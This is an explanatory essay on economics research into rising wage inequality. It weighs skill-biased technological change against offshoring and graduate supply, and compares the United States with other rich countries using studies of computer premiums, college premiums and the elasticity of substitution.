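Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson gave the most successful defence of trade as a cause of rising wage inequality by pointing out that firms import parts as well as finished goods. When an American manufacturer moves assembly to Mexico, it sends away its least-skilled jobs, so the work that stays is more skilled on average. Skill upgrading then appears within the American industry, just as it would if the firm had bought better machines. The jobs that move can be relatively skilled by Mexican standards, so the skill premium can rise in Mexico too. This removes the main objections to the older trade theory. It also means that within-industry evidence alone cannot separate the effects of technology from those of offshoring.

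Feenstra and Hanson then estimated how much offshoring and technology had each contributed to the rise in the relative pay of American non-production workers between 1979 and 1990. With one measure of high-tech equipment, offshoring explained about a quarter of the rise and technology about 30 per cent. When they gave more weight to newer equipment, offshoring's share halved and technology's more than tripled. The estimates depend heavily on how technology is measured, but offshoring explains well under half of the rise with either measure.

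Adrian Wood, one of the strongest advocates of the trade explanation, accepted in 1998 an estimate that put trade's share at no more than 10 per cent. Helpman, drawing on two more decades of research, concludes that trade had an appreciable but modest effect. He also complains that economists too often treat technology as the default explanation when the alternatives look weak.

### Computers and pencils

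The personal computer made the default explanation more convincing because it was an obvious candidate for the technology responsible. IBM introduced its first in 1981, just as the premium began to rise. Adjusted for quality, the price of new microcomputers fell by 28 per cent a year between 1982 and 1988. The share of American workplaces with personal computers rose from less than 10 per cent in 1984 to more than 35 per cent in 1989. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*, a quarter of workers used a computer keyboard at work in 1984 and nearly half did in 1993. Industries where computer use grew fastest also shifted fastest towards more-educated workers, in both services and manufacturing.

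In *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (1991; journal version 1993), Krueger looked for the effect in individual workers' earnings. He used the October 1984 and October 1989 rounds of the Current Population Survey, which asked people whether they used a computer at work. Each round had earnings data for about 13,000 workers. He added a term for computer use to the standard earnings equation.

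In 1989 computer users earned 38 per cent more than non-users. The gap fell to 21 per cent after controlling for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar characteristics. It fell to 14 per cent when people were also compared within 44 occupational groups, and to 11 per cent when they were compared within industries as well. Krueger concluded that the premium for using a computer was 10 to 15 per cent.

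Computers could widen inequality because college graduates were more likely than high-school graduates to use them at work. Between 1984 and 1989 the share using one rose from 42 to 58 per cent among college graduates and from 19 to 29 per cent among high-school graduates. If using a computer raises wages, part of the measured return to education is a return to computer use, and that part grew as more graduates got computers. The return to an extra year of schooling rose by 1.0 percentage point over those five years, but by 0.6 with computer use held constant. Using this and a more flexible version of the equation, Krueger attributed between a third and a half of the increase to computers.

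Krueger knew that employers may give computers to workers who would earn more anyway, and he tested for this in several ways. People who used a computer only at home earned about 7 per cent more than non-users, compared with about 18 per cent for those who used one only at work, so a general liking for computers did not explain much of the premium. Among high-school graduates in a separate survey, controlling for test scores and school grades barely changed it. He also telephoned temporary employment agencies in four cities. The 83 that answered at least some of his questions put the typical pay of a secretary with computer skills at $12.77 an hour, and that of an otherwise identical secretary without them at $9.14. He should have worried more that electronic mail carried the highest premium of any computer task, probably, as he noted, because senior executives used it.

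In *The returns to computer use revisited*, DiNardo and Pischke (1997) tested that worry using three large German surveys that asked workers about many tools besides computers. The German premium for using a computer was very similar to the American one, but workers who used calculators, telephones, or pens and pencils also earned large premiums, as did those who sat down to work. Using a pencil is not a scarce skill, but it is a sign of office work, which pays more than manual work for many reasons. Using a computer may have been the same kind of sign.

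The pencil result means that Krueger's estimate can't be read as showing that giving someone a computer, or the skill to use it, raises their pay by 10 to 15 per cent. It also removes the support for the claim that computers explain a third to a half of the rising return to education, because that calculation assumes computer use causes the whole premium. Spitz-Oener (2007) recalls in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on the wage effects of computer use more or less stopped after the German paper.

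Krueger's evidence on secretaries holds up better. Nearly all secretaries use pencils, so pencils cannot explain why those with word-processing skills earned more. Temp agencies also paid to train their temps, which suggests that the skill was valuable. But this evidence does little to support a theory of the college premium, since higher pay for secretaries does not widen the gap between graduates and everyone else.

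More importantly, SBTC does not require a wage premium for computer users. If cheap computers make engineers more valuable to every firm, competition will raise the pay of all engineers, including those who still work on paper. A comparison of users with non-users will then show no difference, even though computers caused the whole increase. The German result is also consistent with computers complementing skill, which would lead employers to buy them mainly for skilled workers. The individual wage data cannot confirm or rule out this explanation.

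The timing is a more serious problem. According to *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a later reanalysis that also finds Krueger's premium too high, most of the growth in inequality after 1979 came in the early 1980s, when few workplaces had a personal computer. Older machines might explain this early growth. Card and DiNardo cite an estimate that a third of American workers were already in workplaces with access to a mainframe in 1971, and word processors were common before the PC. But if computers were changing work that early, the coincidence between the PC and the turn in the premium is much weaker evidence for the model.

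None of this dislodged the model during the 1990s. Berman and Machin wrote in 2000 that the profession was near a consensus on SBTC, and gave seven findings as the reason. Five were the kind of evidence that came from American industries, such as upgrading within sectors and its correlation with technology, though the wage premium for computer users was not included. The other two were that other rich countries had seen the same upgrading, and in the same industries. Berman and Machin considered these two necessary to the argument, because if technology crosses borders, it cannot favour skilled workers only in the United States.

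## What happened to pay gaps in other rich countries?

SBTC should have left traces in every rich country. Berman, Bound and Machin (1997) argued in *Implications of Skill-Biased Technological Change* that without signs of it throughout the OECD, economists would have to doubt that it had happened in any member country.

### What would count against the theory

The test concerns changes in pay gaps, not their size. American gaps were already larger than most others at the end of the 1970s, which is consistent with the theory. Acemoglu assumes that countries share the same technology but may use it more or less efficiently. Some may also get more out of skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, as long as this advantage stays constant over time. Swedish pay gaps could therefore always be smaller than American ones, but a Swedish gap that stays flat while the American one widens needs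 another explanation.

Firms in different countries may also adopt a technology at different times. Acemoglu treats five years as a reasonable time for a technology to spread between OECD countries. The theory would therefore fit a skill premium that began to rise in 1985 instead of 1980, but not one that stayed flat for three decades, unless something offset the extra demand for skilled workers.

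*A Comparison of Changes in the Structure of Wages in Four OECD Countries* (Katz, Loveman and Blanchflower, 1995) compares the United States and Britain, which had decentralised wage-setting, with France, where it was more centralised, and Japan, which had fast growth and strong exports. These differences make the comparison more informative. Most OECD countries entered the 1980s after a decade in which graduates' pay advantage had shrunk.

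### The spread of wages

The table gives the 90/10 gap in log points. The figures for men come from Freeman and Katz (1995), *Introduction and Summary*, as reprinted by Acemoglu. The other figures cover men and women in full-time work and come from the OECD's earnings database. *Inequalities of Employment and Wages in OECD Countries* (Glyn, 2001) calculates the yearly changes, and the levels are from the OECD's *Statistical Annex* (2007).

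| | Men, about 1980 | Men, about 1990 | All, change per year, about 1980–2000 | All, 1995 | All, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 123 | 140 | +1.0 | 152 | 158 |
| Britain | 88 | 116 | +0.7 | 125 | 126 |
| Canada | 125 | 138 | +0.3 | 125 | 132 |
| Sweden | 77 | 77 | +0.5 | 79 | 85 |
| Germany | – | – | +0.4 | 103 | 114 |
| France | – | – | −0.3 | 112 | 113 |
| Japan | – | – | −0.1 | 110 | 114 |
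| Italy | – | – | +0.8 | – | – |

The dates differ for some countries. Glyn's series starts in 1984 for Germany and 1986 for Italy, and ends in 1994 for Canada. The 1995 levels for Canada and Sweden are actually from 1997, and the 2005 level for Germany is from 2002.

The figures for men in the 1980s match the usual account of the puzzle. The gap widened by 28 log points in Britain, 17 in the United States and 13 in Canada. In Sweden it was the same at the end of the decade as at the start. Freeman and Katz give two figures for West Germany, where it narrowed from 96 to 91.

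The contrast between widening pay gaps in America and Britain and stable ones in continental Europe fits the 1990s less well than the 1980s. Glyn finds that the 90/10 ratio in the median of ten countries grew by 0.2 per cent a year in the 1980s and 0.8 per cent in the 1990s. Britain's gap stopped widening, while Sweden's and Germany's started to grow. France is the clearest exception to the American pattern, since its gap narrowed before 2000 and hardly moved afterwards. Italy's gap grew almost as fast as the American one between 1986 and 1996, which contradicts the idea that pay gaps were stable across the continent.

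The contrast also depends on whether the figures include women. Among men alone, the ratio grew by 1.4 per cent a year in the United States, 0.9 in Germany and 1.6 in Italy, and Glyn finds no obvious difference between Europe and the OECD as a whole. Among all workers, it typically grew about half as fast because women's pay was catching up with men's. Studies of men alone therefore overstate how much inequality rose and can make Europe look more like the United States than it was.

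In most countries the widening happened in the top half of the distribution. Even in the United States, the top half accounted for about two thirds of it. The 50/10 ratio grew by less than 0.5 per cent a year in every country in Glyn's data, and it shrank in Germany, France and Italy. High pay was rising in Europe, but low-paid workers there were keeping up with the middle.

Real wages at the bottom could also move very differently in countries with similar changes in relative pay. Glyn estimates that the real wages of the lowest-paid tenth fell by 0.8 per cent a year in the United States over two decades but rose by 2.0 per cent a year in Britain.

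### The college premium

The evidence on the college premium, given here in per cent, is patchier. The early figures are Acemoglu's, for men who headed a household and worked full-time all year. The 2015 figures are from Our World in Data's *Earnings of tertiary-educated workers relative to workers with upper-secondary education, 2015*, and the 2023 ones from the OECD's *What are the earnings advantages to education?*

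| | Earliest figure | Mid to late 1990s | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31 (1981) | 68 (1997) | 74 | – |
| Britain | 28 (1979) | 42 (1995) | 53 | under 40 |
| Canada | 30 (1987) | 38 (1997) | – | under 40 |
| Germany | 34 (1989) | 35 (1994) | 66 | – |
| Sweden | 75 (1981) | 38 (1995) | 17 | 25 or less |
| France | – | – | 54 | – |
| Japan | – | – | 52 | – |
| Italy | – | – | 41 | 41 or less |

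The first two columns are roughly comparable with each other but not with the last two, because Acemoglu's estimates adjust for age, while the later figures are simple averages that include women. The later figures also depend on the mix of degrees. According to the OECD, a short vocational degree raises pay by 17 per cent on average, a bachelor's degree by 39 per cent and a master's or doctorate by 83 per cent. If two countries pay the same for each type of degree, the one with a larger share of master's graduates will have a larger premium. An older workforce also raises the figure, since the premium is 39 per cent for people aged 25 to 34 and 67 per cent for those aged 45 to 54.

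Comparing figures across the whole row would be misleading. The German figures, for example, appear to double between 1994 and 2015, but Doepke and Gaetani (2024), in *Why Didn't the College Premium Rise Everywhere?*, find that the German premium fell between 1980 and 2006, rose slightly, and was about the same in 2013 as in 1980. Over the same three decades, the American premium rose by more than 30 percentage points. The premium also grew substantially in Canada and Britain, but barely changed in several continental economies. Germany is the most difficult case for SBTC because it is Europe's largest economy and technically advanced, so a lack of access to new machinery is not a plausible explanation.

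German wages became more unequal even though the college premium stayed flat. In the OECD's figures, the 90/10 gap grew by about 11 log points between 1995 and 2002, and three quarters of that growth was between the middle and the bottom. In *Revisiting the German Wage Structure* (2009), Dustmann, Ludsteck and Schönberg used social security records to show that wages began to spread out in the top half in the 1980s and in the bottom half in the 1990s. They thought technology caused the change at the top, as in the United States. They attributed the change at the bottom mainly to shifts in labour-market institutions and the supply of workers, which came about a decade later than in America. On this evidence, Germany was less of an exception in the 1980s than the survey data had suggested, but its flat college premium remains unexplained.

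Wage inequality also rose in Italy, even though the skill premium there did not change in the 1980s, according to Berman and colleagues. *Growing Income Inequality in the United States and Other Advanced Economies* (Hoffmann, Lee and Lemieux, 2020) compares the United States with the largest European economies. Inequality had grown fast in Germany, Italy and Britain, but not in France. Education accounted for much of the growth in the United States, but it was a minor factor in Europe outside Germany.

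### The very top

The 90/10 gap and the college premium do not track the highest incomes closely. *Top Incomes in the Long Run of History* (Atkinson, Piketty and Saez, 2011) tracks them using tax records from more than twenty countries. Over the previous thirty years, the share of income going to the top one per cent had risen substantially in English-speaking countries, but not in continental Europe or Japan. Part of the rise came from a surge in very high salaries.

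SBTC is a poor explanation for the pay of the top one per cent, even though countries divide on top pay in much the same way as they do on the college premium. A technology that made graduates in general more valuable would have raised the pay of teachers and engineers along with that of chief executives. Explanations specific to the English-speaking countries, such as the way company boards set executives' pay, fit the pattern better.

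The OECD's *Divided We Stand* reports that market incomes, which include self-employment income and returns on capital as well as wages, became more unequal in almost all member countries between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s.

### What the figures leave out

Most early cross-country estimates rely on the Luxembourg Income Study, a collection of national household surveys that researchers have tried to make comparable. Acemoglu, who uses it, warns that important problems remain. The surveys for Britain and Sweden have no consistent information on education, so his figures for these two countries compare broad groups of occupations instead. The sharp fall in his Swedish "college premium" is therefore a fall in the pay of professionals and managers relative to other workers.

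The Dutch figures show how a change in survey categories can affect measured pay gaps. In Acemoglu's data, the number of graduates per other worker rose from 0.10 in 1983 to 0.25 in 1987, far too fast for any university system to have produced. The survey had changed its education groups between those years. The estimated premium fell from 36 to 22 per cent over the same period, as one would expect if some less-educated workers had been reclassified as graduates.

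Some of the surveys, including those for Belgium and France, record income after tax. A progressive tax takes a larger share from high earners, so it makes pay gaps look smaller, and a tax reform can look like a change in wages. The French data had other faults, and Acemoglu dropped France from his analysis. Without France, a comparison of the United States with continental Europe lacks one of its most useful cases.

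Acemoglu's sample also includes only men who head households, because some of the surveys lack earnings for anyone else. This matters most for measuring the supply of skills, because the sample would not show whether educated women were entering work faster in one country than in another.

Some of the wage figures are hard to believe. The 90/10 gap among Danish men jumps from 91 log points in 1987 to 131 in 1992, then falls to 110 in 1995. The 1989 gap among West German men is 119 log points in the Luxembourg data but below 100 in both of Freeman and Katz's figures. Errors of this size are larger than the whole American increase during the 1980s, so no single country's figure is very reliable. It is safer to conclude that American and British pay gaps widened much more in the 1980s than those of most other countries, because several independent sources show this.

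Wage data also leave out people without jobs. If the lowest-paid tenth of workers lose their jobs, the worker who used to be at the 19th percentile is now at the 10th, and the 90/10 gap shrinks. Between 1979 and 1992, unemployment rose from 5.9 to 10.2 per cent in France and from 3.2 to 7.7 per cent in Germany, but only from 5.8 to 7.4 per cent in the United States.

For the late 1990s, Glyn ranked people aged 25 to 64 by schooling and compared employment rates in the top and bottom quarters.

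| | Bottom quarter employed, % | Top quarter employed, % | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 74 | 84 | 10 |
| Sweden | 67 | 85 | 18 |
| United States | 68 | 86 | 18 |
| France | 53 | 79 | 26 |
| Canada | 56 | 83 | 27 |
| Britain | 59 | 88 | 29 |
| West Germany | 51 | 79 | 29 |
| Italy | 33 | 74 | 41 |

The American employment figures are somewhat too high because they leave out the 1.75 million people who were in prison or jail in 1997, most of whom had little schooling. Even so, people missing from the workforce could hide a good deal of inequality in Italy, and some in Germany and France. They are less likely to do so in Sweden and Japan, where the least educated were at least as likely to work as in the United States. Britain had both a large rise in pay gaps and a large gap in employment.

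### Did employers elsewhere hire more skilled workers?

If SBTC raised demand for skilled workers, they should have become a larger share of employment within industries in every rich country, as they did in the United States, even where their relative pay was not falling. The shift should also have been largest in the same industries, because a printing works in Denmark buys much the same equipment as one in Ohio.

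Berman and colleagues tested both predictions on United Nations data for 28 manufacturing industries. They started with the twelve countries with usable data that had the highest income per head in 1985, and counted all non-production workers as skilled. Ten of them had figures for the 1980s. The table gives the average yearly rise in the skilled share of manufacturing jobs, in percentage points, and how much of that rise happened within industries. The last column shows how skilled workers' pay changed relative to other workers' pay.

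| | Rise in skilled share per year | Within industries, % | Relative pay of skilled workers in the 1980s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 0.64 | 79 | modest fall |
| Denmark | 0.41 | 87 | large rise |
| Australia | 0.36 | 99 | modest rise |
| Belgium | 0.32 | 49 | large fall |
| United States | 0.30 | 73 | large rise |
| Luxembourg | 0.30 | 143 | not known |
| Britain | 0.29 | 94 | large rise |
| Austria | 0.19 | 73 | large rise |
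| Sweden | 0.12 | 59 | modest rise |
| Japan | 0.06 | 121 | modest rise |

A figure above 100 per cent means that jobs were moving towards less skill-intensive industries, but upgrading within industries more than offset this. The skilled share rose in all ten countries, and everywhere except Belgium most of the rise was within industries. In seven of the ten, employers hired relatively more skilled workers even as those workers' relative wages rose, which is hard to explain without a rise in demand. Finland and Belgium are weaker evidence, since skilled workers there were becoming cheaper and employers had a reason to hire more of them without any new technology.

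The sample also omits France and Italy, and covers West Germany only for the 1970s. West Germany's skilled share rose quickly in that decade, by 0.48 points a year, but the relative pay of non-production workers was falling in most of the sample countries. The countries at the centre of the puzzle are therefore mostly missing from the best evidence that they shared in the technological change.

The evidence largely supported the second prediction. Berman and colleagues calculated the correlation between skill upgrading across industries in each pair of nine countries. Of the 36 correlations, 34 were positive, and more than a third were statistically significant. The correlation with the United States was strong for Britain (0.76), Denmark (0.73) and Finland (0.59), and weaker for Sweden (0.43). Japan and Belgium had no significant correlation with any other country. The Nordic results are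 the most persuasive, because Nordic unions and trade were so different from those in the United States.

Electrical machinery, other machinery (including computers), and printing and publishing together accounted for 40 per cent of the upgrading within industries, though they had only 27 per cent of the jobs. Case studies describe all three as heavy users of microprocessors in the 1980s. Newspapers, for example, began to sort and fold their pages automatically. At one of the American plants Berman and colleagues visited, a metalworks, each machine used to need its own operator, who watched it by eye. Under the new system, one operator at a console ran three machines, each three times as fast as before, so output per worker rose ninefold.

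Offshoring could produce a similar pattern if firms in every rich country were sending the same kinds of unskilled work abroad. For the United States, Berman and colleagues assumed that imported materials had replaced only production workers, which should exaggerate the effect. Even then, offshoring explained only 16 per cent of the fall in production workers' share of manufacturing jobs between 1973 and 1987. Feenstra and Hanson's estimate was as high as 51 per cent, and in the car industry imported parts could account for the entire shift. But electrical machinery is the only one of the three leading industries where offshoring was an obvious possibility, since newspapers, for example, were hard to print abroad.

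### Was the shift equally strong everywhere?

These results show that demand for skilled workers moved in the same direction in many countries, but the puzzle depends on how far it moved in each. Acemoglu objects that skill upgrading in every country does not mean SBTC was equally fast everywhere, and that estimating its overall speed from industry data requires strong assumptions.

In the two-skill model, the skilled share of employment can rise at the same rate in two countries even though demand for skill grows twice as fast in one of them. Suppose the share rises from 30 to 33 per cent in both over a decade. The number of skilled workers per less-skilled worker then rises by 14 log points, which at Katz and Murphy's elasticity of substitution of 1.41 should lower the skill premium by about 10 log points. If the premium stays flat in one country and rises by 10 log points in the other,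 demand must have pushed it up by about 10 log points in the first and 20 in the second.

Berman and colleagues found that skill upgrading within industries was about seven times as fast in Finland as in Sweden, but they were reluctant to conclude that technology had changed faster in Finland, because differences in wages could have produced the same result. Their evidence therefore does not show whether the premium stayed flat in some countries because demand rose less there, or because the supply of graduates or the rules of wage-setting held it down.

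## Did a larger supply of skilled workers hold pay gaps down?

The simplest explanation of Europe's flat pay gaps is consistent with SBTC. Under this explanation, technology raised the demand for skill equally fast in every rich country. Universities elsewhere produced enough graduates to keep up, while in the United States the growth of supply slowed after 1979. The college premium therefore rose in the United States but not in countries where supply grew faster.

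For this to work, supply elsewhere must have grown faster by a particular amount, which depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ.

### How many extra graduates would it take?

In the two-skill model, the difference in premium growth between two countries with the same technology equals the difference in their supply growth divided by σ. If the American premium rises by 20 log points in a decade while another country's stays flat, the other country's relative supply of skilled workers must have grown by 20 × σ log points more than America's.

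| σ | Extra growth in relative supply, log points | Extra growth in graduates per other worker, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 28 | 32 |
| 2 | 40 | 49 |
| 4 | 80 | 123 |

On Bound and Johnson's figures, the relative supply of graduates in the United States grew by about 29 log points a decade in the 1980s. With σ at 1.4, the other country therefore needs growth of 57 log points over a decade, or 77 per cent more graduates per non-graduate worker. With σ at 4, it needs 109 log points, which nearly triples the ratio. New graduates join the workforce only one year-group at a time, so even a country that suddenly doubled its university intake would struggle to raise the ratio that much in ten years.

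### Acemoglu's test

Using household surveys from 1979 to 1997, Acemoglu compared the actual premium in eleven countries besides the United States with the premium that supply growth should have produced. He first worked out how far demand had shifted in the United States. Between 1981 and 1995, the American premium rose by 24 log points while relative supply grew by 26. With σ at 1.4, this growth in supply alone would have lowered the premium by 19 log points, so demand must have raised it by 43.

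He then assumed that demand shifted by the same amount in every country, and subtracted each country's supply growth divided by σ. Sweden's relative supply of skilled workers grew by 38 log points over the same years, which lowers the predicted change in the premium by 27 log points, to a rise of 16. The Swedish premium actually fell by 24.

Acemoglu repeated the exercise with σ set to 2. In a second version, he used the average yearly American demand shift between 1974 and 1997 instead of the shift in the matching years, to allow for countries that adopt technology a few years late. The pattern was much the same each time, except in Israel, where the premium rose much less than predicted in the first version but not in the second.

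The table applies the first version to Acemoglu's published figures, in log points. Where a survey falls between the published American years, the calculation uses the nearest of those years, so the predictions are approximate. Acemoglu did not try a σ of 4, but some later estimates are that high.

| | Years | Growth in relative supply | Predicted change in premium, σ = 1.4 | σ = 2 | σ = 4 | Actual change |
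|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1987–95 | +32 | 0 | +4 | +8 | +3 |
| Norway | 1986–95 | +30 | +6 | +9 | +12 | 0 |
| Canada | 1987–97 | +46 | −6 | 0 | +7 | +6 |
| Britain | 1979–95 | +68 | −5 | +3 | +14 | +10 |
| Belgium | 1985–96 | +27 | +8 | +10 | +13 | −4 |
| Sweden | 1981–95 | +38 | +16 | +18 | +21 | −24 |
| Denmark | 1987–97 | +2 | +26 | +22 | +18 | −9 |

Acemoglu judged that the predicted skill premium matched the actual one well in Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway, and reasonably well in Germany. The British premium rose more than predicted. In Belgium, Denmark and Sweden, the predicted premium rose substantially while the actual one stayed flat or fell. Supply explained more than he had expected, but he concluded that demand for skill must have grown more slowly in those three countries than in America.

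The three failures are not equally serious. With σ at 1.4, the prediction for Belgium is off by about 12 log points, hardly more than the one for Canada, which is off by about 11 in the other direction, and the Belgian surveys record income after tax. The error for Denmark is much larger because its relative supply barely grew, so its premium should have risen faster than America's. But the Danish supply figures are odd. The number of graduates per other worker rises from 0.23 in 1987 to 0.26 in 1992 and falls back to 0.23 by 1997, although this ratio does not normally fall that quickly.

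Whether the model fits Sweden depends on the dates. Between 1981 and 1987 Sweden's skill premium rose by about 3 log points, close to the rise of about 4 that the model predicts with σ at 1.4. Almost all of the discrepancy arises between the 1987 and 1992 surveys, when the measured premium fell from 59 to 36 log points. The Swedish figures compare occupations, so either a change in how the survey classified jobs or a real change in pay could have caused part of the drop. Supply accounts well for Sweden in the 1980s, the decade that gave rise to the puzzle. Most of the other countries' surveys begin too late to test that decade properly.

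In the simplest version of the wage-floor explanation, employers respond to high minimum pay by hiring fewer unskilled workers. The supply figures count only people in work, so they would already reflect that response, and large prediction errors therefore count against this explanation too.

### The dispute over σ

Most economists who use the model set σ near 1.5, but the evidence for that value is weaker than their agreement suggests. *Skilled and Unskilled Labor Are Less Substitutable than Commonly Thought* (Havranek, Irsova and colleagues, 2021) collected 729 estimates from 76 studies. The median was 1.4 and the mean 1.9, but only about a third of the estimates lay between 1 and 2, and the full set ranged from −437 to 1,000. The extreme values arise because many studies estimate 1/σ, the effect of supply on pay, and then invert it. Inverting a number close to zero gives a very large positive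 or negative number.

They argued that the true value for the United States was between 0.6 and 0.9. Researchers tend not to report a negative σ, which makes no sense in theory, or a σ close to zero, which looks like a failed study, so the published average is too high. Errors in the data also make σ look larger than it is, because they pull estimates of 1/σ towards zero.

The same four economists later reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Publication and Attenuation Biases in Measuring Skill Substitution* (2024) puts the mean σ at 4, with a lower bound of 2. This time they looked for missing estimates of 1/σ instead of σ. A researcher who estimates 1/σ at 0.1, with a wide margin of error, has found no clear effect of supply on pay and is less likely to publish than one who gets 0.7. If so, the missing results are mostly high values of σ, and correcting for them raises the average by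 more than correcting for errors in the data lowers it.

This reversal matters a great deal for the cross-country puzzle. If σ is 0.7, a country needs only 14 log points of extra growth in the supply of skilled workers to avoid a 20-point rise in the skill premium like the American one, but if σ is 4, it needs 80.

Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2022), in *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, reached a high value of σ by a different method. Schooling has expanded greatly across the world since 1960, yet the proportional gain in pay from an extra year of it has not fallen. They calculated what change in technology would have kept that gain steady in 60 countries between 1960 and 2010. If σ were 1.5, the best technology available to workers without secondary schooling, who averaged about 40 per cent of the population, would have had to become 98 per cent less productive. If that technology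 did not deteriorate at all, σ must be at least about 4.

Bils and colleagues attribute the lower American estimates to their short time horizon. Studies in the tradition of Katz and Murphy estimate σ from the years when pay and supply depart from a long-run trend. Employers cannot reorganise much in a year or two. Over decades they can buy equipment and adopt methods that suit a more educated workforce, which makes graduates more valuable and partly offsets the effect of their greater numbers.

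The bound is limited here because it covers all levels of schooling, and much of the expansion since 1960 was in secondary education. Bils and colleagues allow for low substitution between some groups, such as graduates and everyone else, as long as substitution is high overall.

Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2021), in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*, look only at those two groups in America but nevertheless get a similar answer. They questioned the assumption that a graduate aged 30 to 35 in 2000 supplied the same skill as one of the same age in the 1960s. The mix of people who go to college, and what they learn afterwards, change from one generation to the next. Young workers' pay also rises as they learn, so it mixes changes in skill with changes in the price of skill. The study therefore measured the price from changes in the pay of older workers, who have mostly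 stopped investing in new skills. This gave a higher σ, which Bils and colleagues report as between 4 and 5 and regard as a medium-term value. Bowlus and colleagues also found that much of the rise in the American premium came from graduates becoming more skilled relative to other workers.

Raising σ from 1.4 to 4 makes the table's predictions more accurate for Britain and Canada but less accurate for Finland, Norway, Belgium and Sweden. Supply no longer explains the outcomes well in the countries where it had seemed to. Finland's faster supply growth, for instance, lowers its predicted premium relative to America's by only 4 log points, compared with 12 when σ is 1.4.

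A high long-run σ also undermines the assumption that technology changed in the same way everywhere. If σ is high because employers adapt their technology to the workers available, countries where the number of graduates grew fastest should have the most skill-biased technology. Faster growth in the supply of graduates in Europe would then have raised European demand for them, which is the opposite of what Acemoglu inferred for Sweden and Denmark.

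### Cohorts and the Japanese case

Comparing age groups within a country gives evidence about supply that doesn't depend on comparing surveys from different countries. Card and Lemieux (2001), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, studied the United States, Britain and Canada. In all three, the college wage premium rose for younger men and changed much less for older ones. Educational attainment had grown more slowly among men born from about the early 1950s on, so young graduates became scarce relative to the steadily growing demand for them. Older men belonged to generations in which attainment had risen faster.

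This explanation requires that workers of different ages cannot easily replace each other. A law firm that wants a partner with thirty years' experience cannot hire two 28-year-olds instead, so a shortage of young graduates raises mainly young graduates' pay. If employers could freely swap workers of one age for another, the graduate pay premium would rise and fall together at every age. Card and Lemieux therefore divided both graduates and non-graduates by age in their version of the model.

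Their result supports the supply explanation because it links the timing of changes in the premium to the size of particular cohorts. A computer revolution affecting all graduates at once would not produce that link. Bowlus and colleagues explain the same pattern by skill rather than scarcity. They argue that graduates in later cohorts had become more skilled relative to other workers of their age, which would widen the pay gap among the young first even if employers treated workers of all ages as interchangeable.

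Japan is the natural test outside the English-speaking countries because its premium stayed fairly flat. Kawaguchi and Mori (2016), in *Why Has Wage Inequality Evolved So Differently between Japan and the US?*, attribute the difference between the two countries mainly to faster growth in the number of college-educated workers in Japan. This explanation is weaker if demand for skill grew more slowly in Japan than in the United States, because a smaller increase in graduates would then have kept the premium flat. In Berman and colleagues' manufacturing data, the skilled share of jobs rose only a fifth as fast in Japan as in the United States during the 1980s, and the Japanese pattern across industries matched no other country's.

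Measuring demand directly avoids assuming that it grew equally everywhere. In *ICT Capital-Skill Complementarity and Wage Inequality*, Taniguchi and Yamada (2019) did this for 14 OECD countries between 1970 and 2005, using a version of the equipment model that Krusell and colleagues had estimated for the United States. They split each country's change in the premium into three parts: the relative number of graduates, the amount of information and communication technology (ICT) per graduate, and a remainder for technology they could not measure.

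The first two parts explained most of the change in most of the countries. ICT grew enough to raise the premium in most of them, so the larger supply of skilled workers had a rise in demand to offset. Adding graduates also left each graduate with less ICT, and Taniguchi and Yamada warn that studies which ignore this will underestimate the effect of expanding higher education on pay gaps.

Their data do not support an equal shift in demand, however, because some countries invested far more heavily in ICT than others. Across countries, ICT made up between 0.2 and 2.4 per cent of capital in the 1970s and between 5 and 21 per cent in the 2000s. In the same data, the premium trended upward in Germany and had no clear trend in Britain, the reverse of the usual account. One reason may be that the figures cover all workers, including part-timers, the self-employed and people working in family businesses.

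### Falling premiums since the 1990s

The number of graduates kept growing after the period that Acemoglu studied. O'Mahony, Robinson and Vecchi (2026), in *Working in an Immaterial World*, followed 17 industries in eight countries from 1995 to 2019. Averaged across countries and industries, graduates' wage premium over all non-graduates fell from 54 log points in 2000 to 40 in 2019, so graduates went from earning 72 per cent more to about 50 per cent more. The fall began before the financial crisis of 2007. The table gives each country's average in log points.

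| | 1995–2005 | 2006–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 70 | 46 |
| Italy | 60 | 38 |
| France | 45 | 37 |
| Britain | 53 | 49 |
| Spain | 42 | 39 |
| Finland | 36 | 35 |
| Germany | 56 | 56 |
| United States | 54 | 56 |

O'Mahony and colleagues attribute the fall in the graduate premium mainly to supply. Graduates' share of employment rose from just under 25 per cent to nearly 40 per cent, doubling the ratio of graduates to other workers. They estimate that a 1 per cent rise in this ratio lowers the premium by about 0.21 per cent, so the doubling should have lowered it by roughly 15 log points, which is close to the measured fall.

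Supply accounts for the fall in the premium less well once technology is included. In the simplest equation, the technology trend raises the premium by half a log point a year, or about 12 log points over the whole period, which cancels most of the effect of supply. For 2006 to 2019 alone, the estimated effect of supply is stronger, at 0.33 per cent, but so is the effect of computers and software. Supply evidently pushed the premium down, but these figures do not show that it explains the whole fall.

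The implied σ is about 4.8 for the full period and 3.0 for 2006 to 2019, well above Katz and Murphy's estimate. With σ that high, supply can still affect pay gaps if it grows enough over a long enough time, but it can't easily produce large differences between countries within a decade.

The expansion of higher education may also have lowered the average graduate's skill, though Katz and Murphy discounted this possibility for America. O'Mahony and colleagues cite evidence that graduates in jobs that do not need a degree earn less than graduates in matching jobs, with the gap ranging from 21 per cent in Finland to 43 per cent in France. If the graduate premium fell because graduates were less skilled, expansion would still have caused the fall, but the fall would not show that a larger supply of skill had lowered its price. Neither explanation easily fits Britain, where the premium held fairly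 steady through an unusually large rise in graduate numbers.

### Are workers elsewhere more alike in skill?

Because degrees are a poor guide to skill when school systems differ, some economists have compared adults' actual skills instead. If German school-leavers read and calculate nearly as well as German graduates, while American school-leavers are far behind American graduates, the pay gap between the two groups would be smaller in Germany even if skill had the same price in both countries. Germany would also have fewer very low-skilled workers competing for simple jobs, which could raise pay at the bottom.

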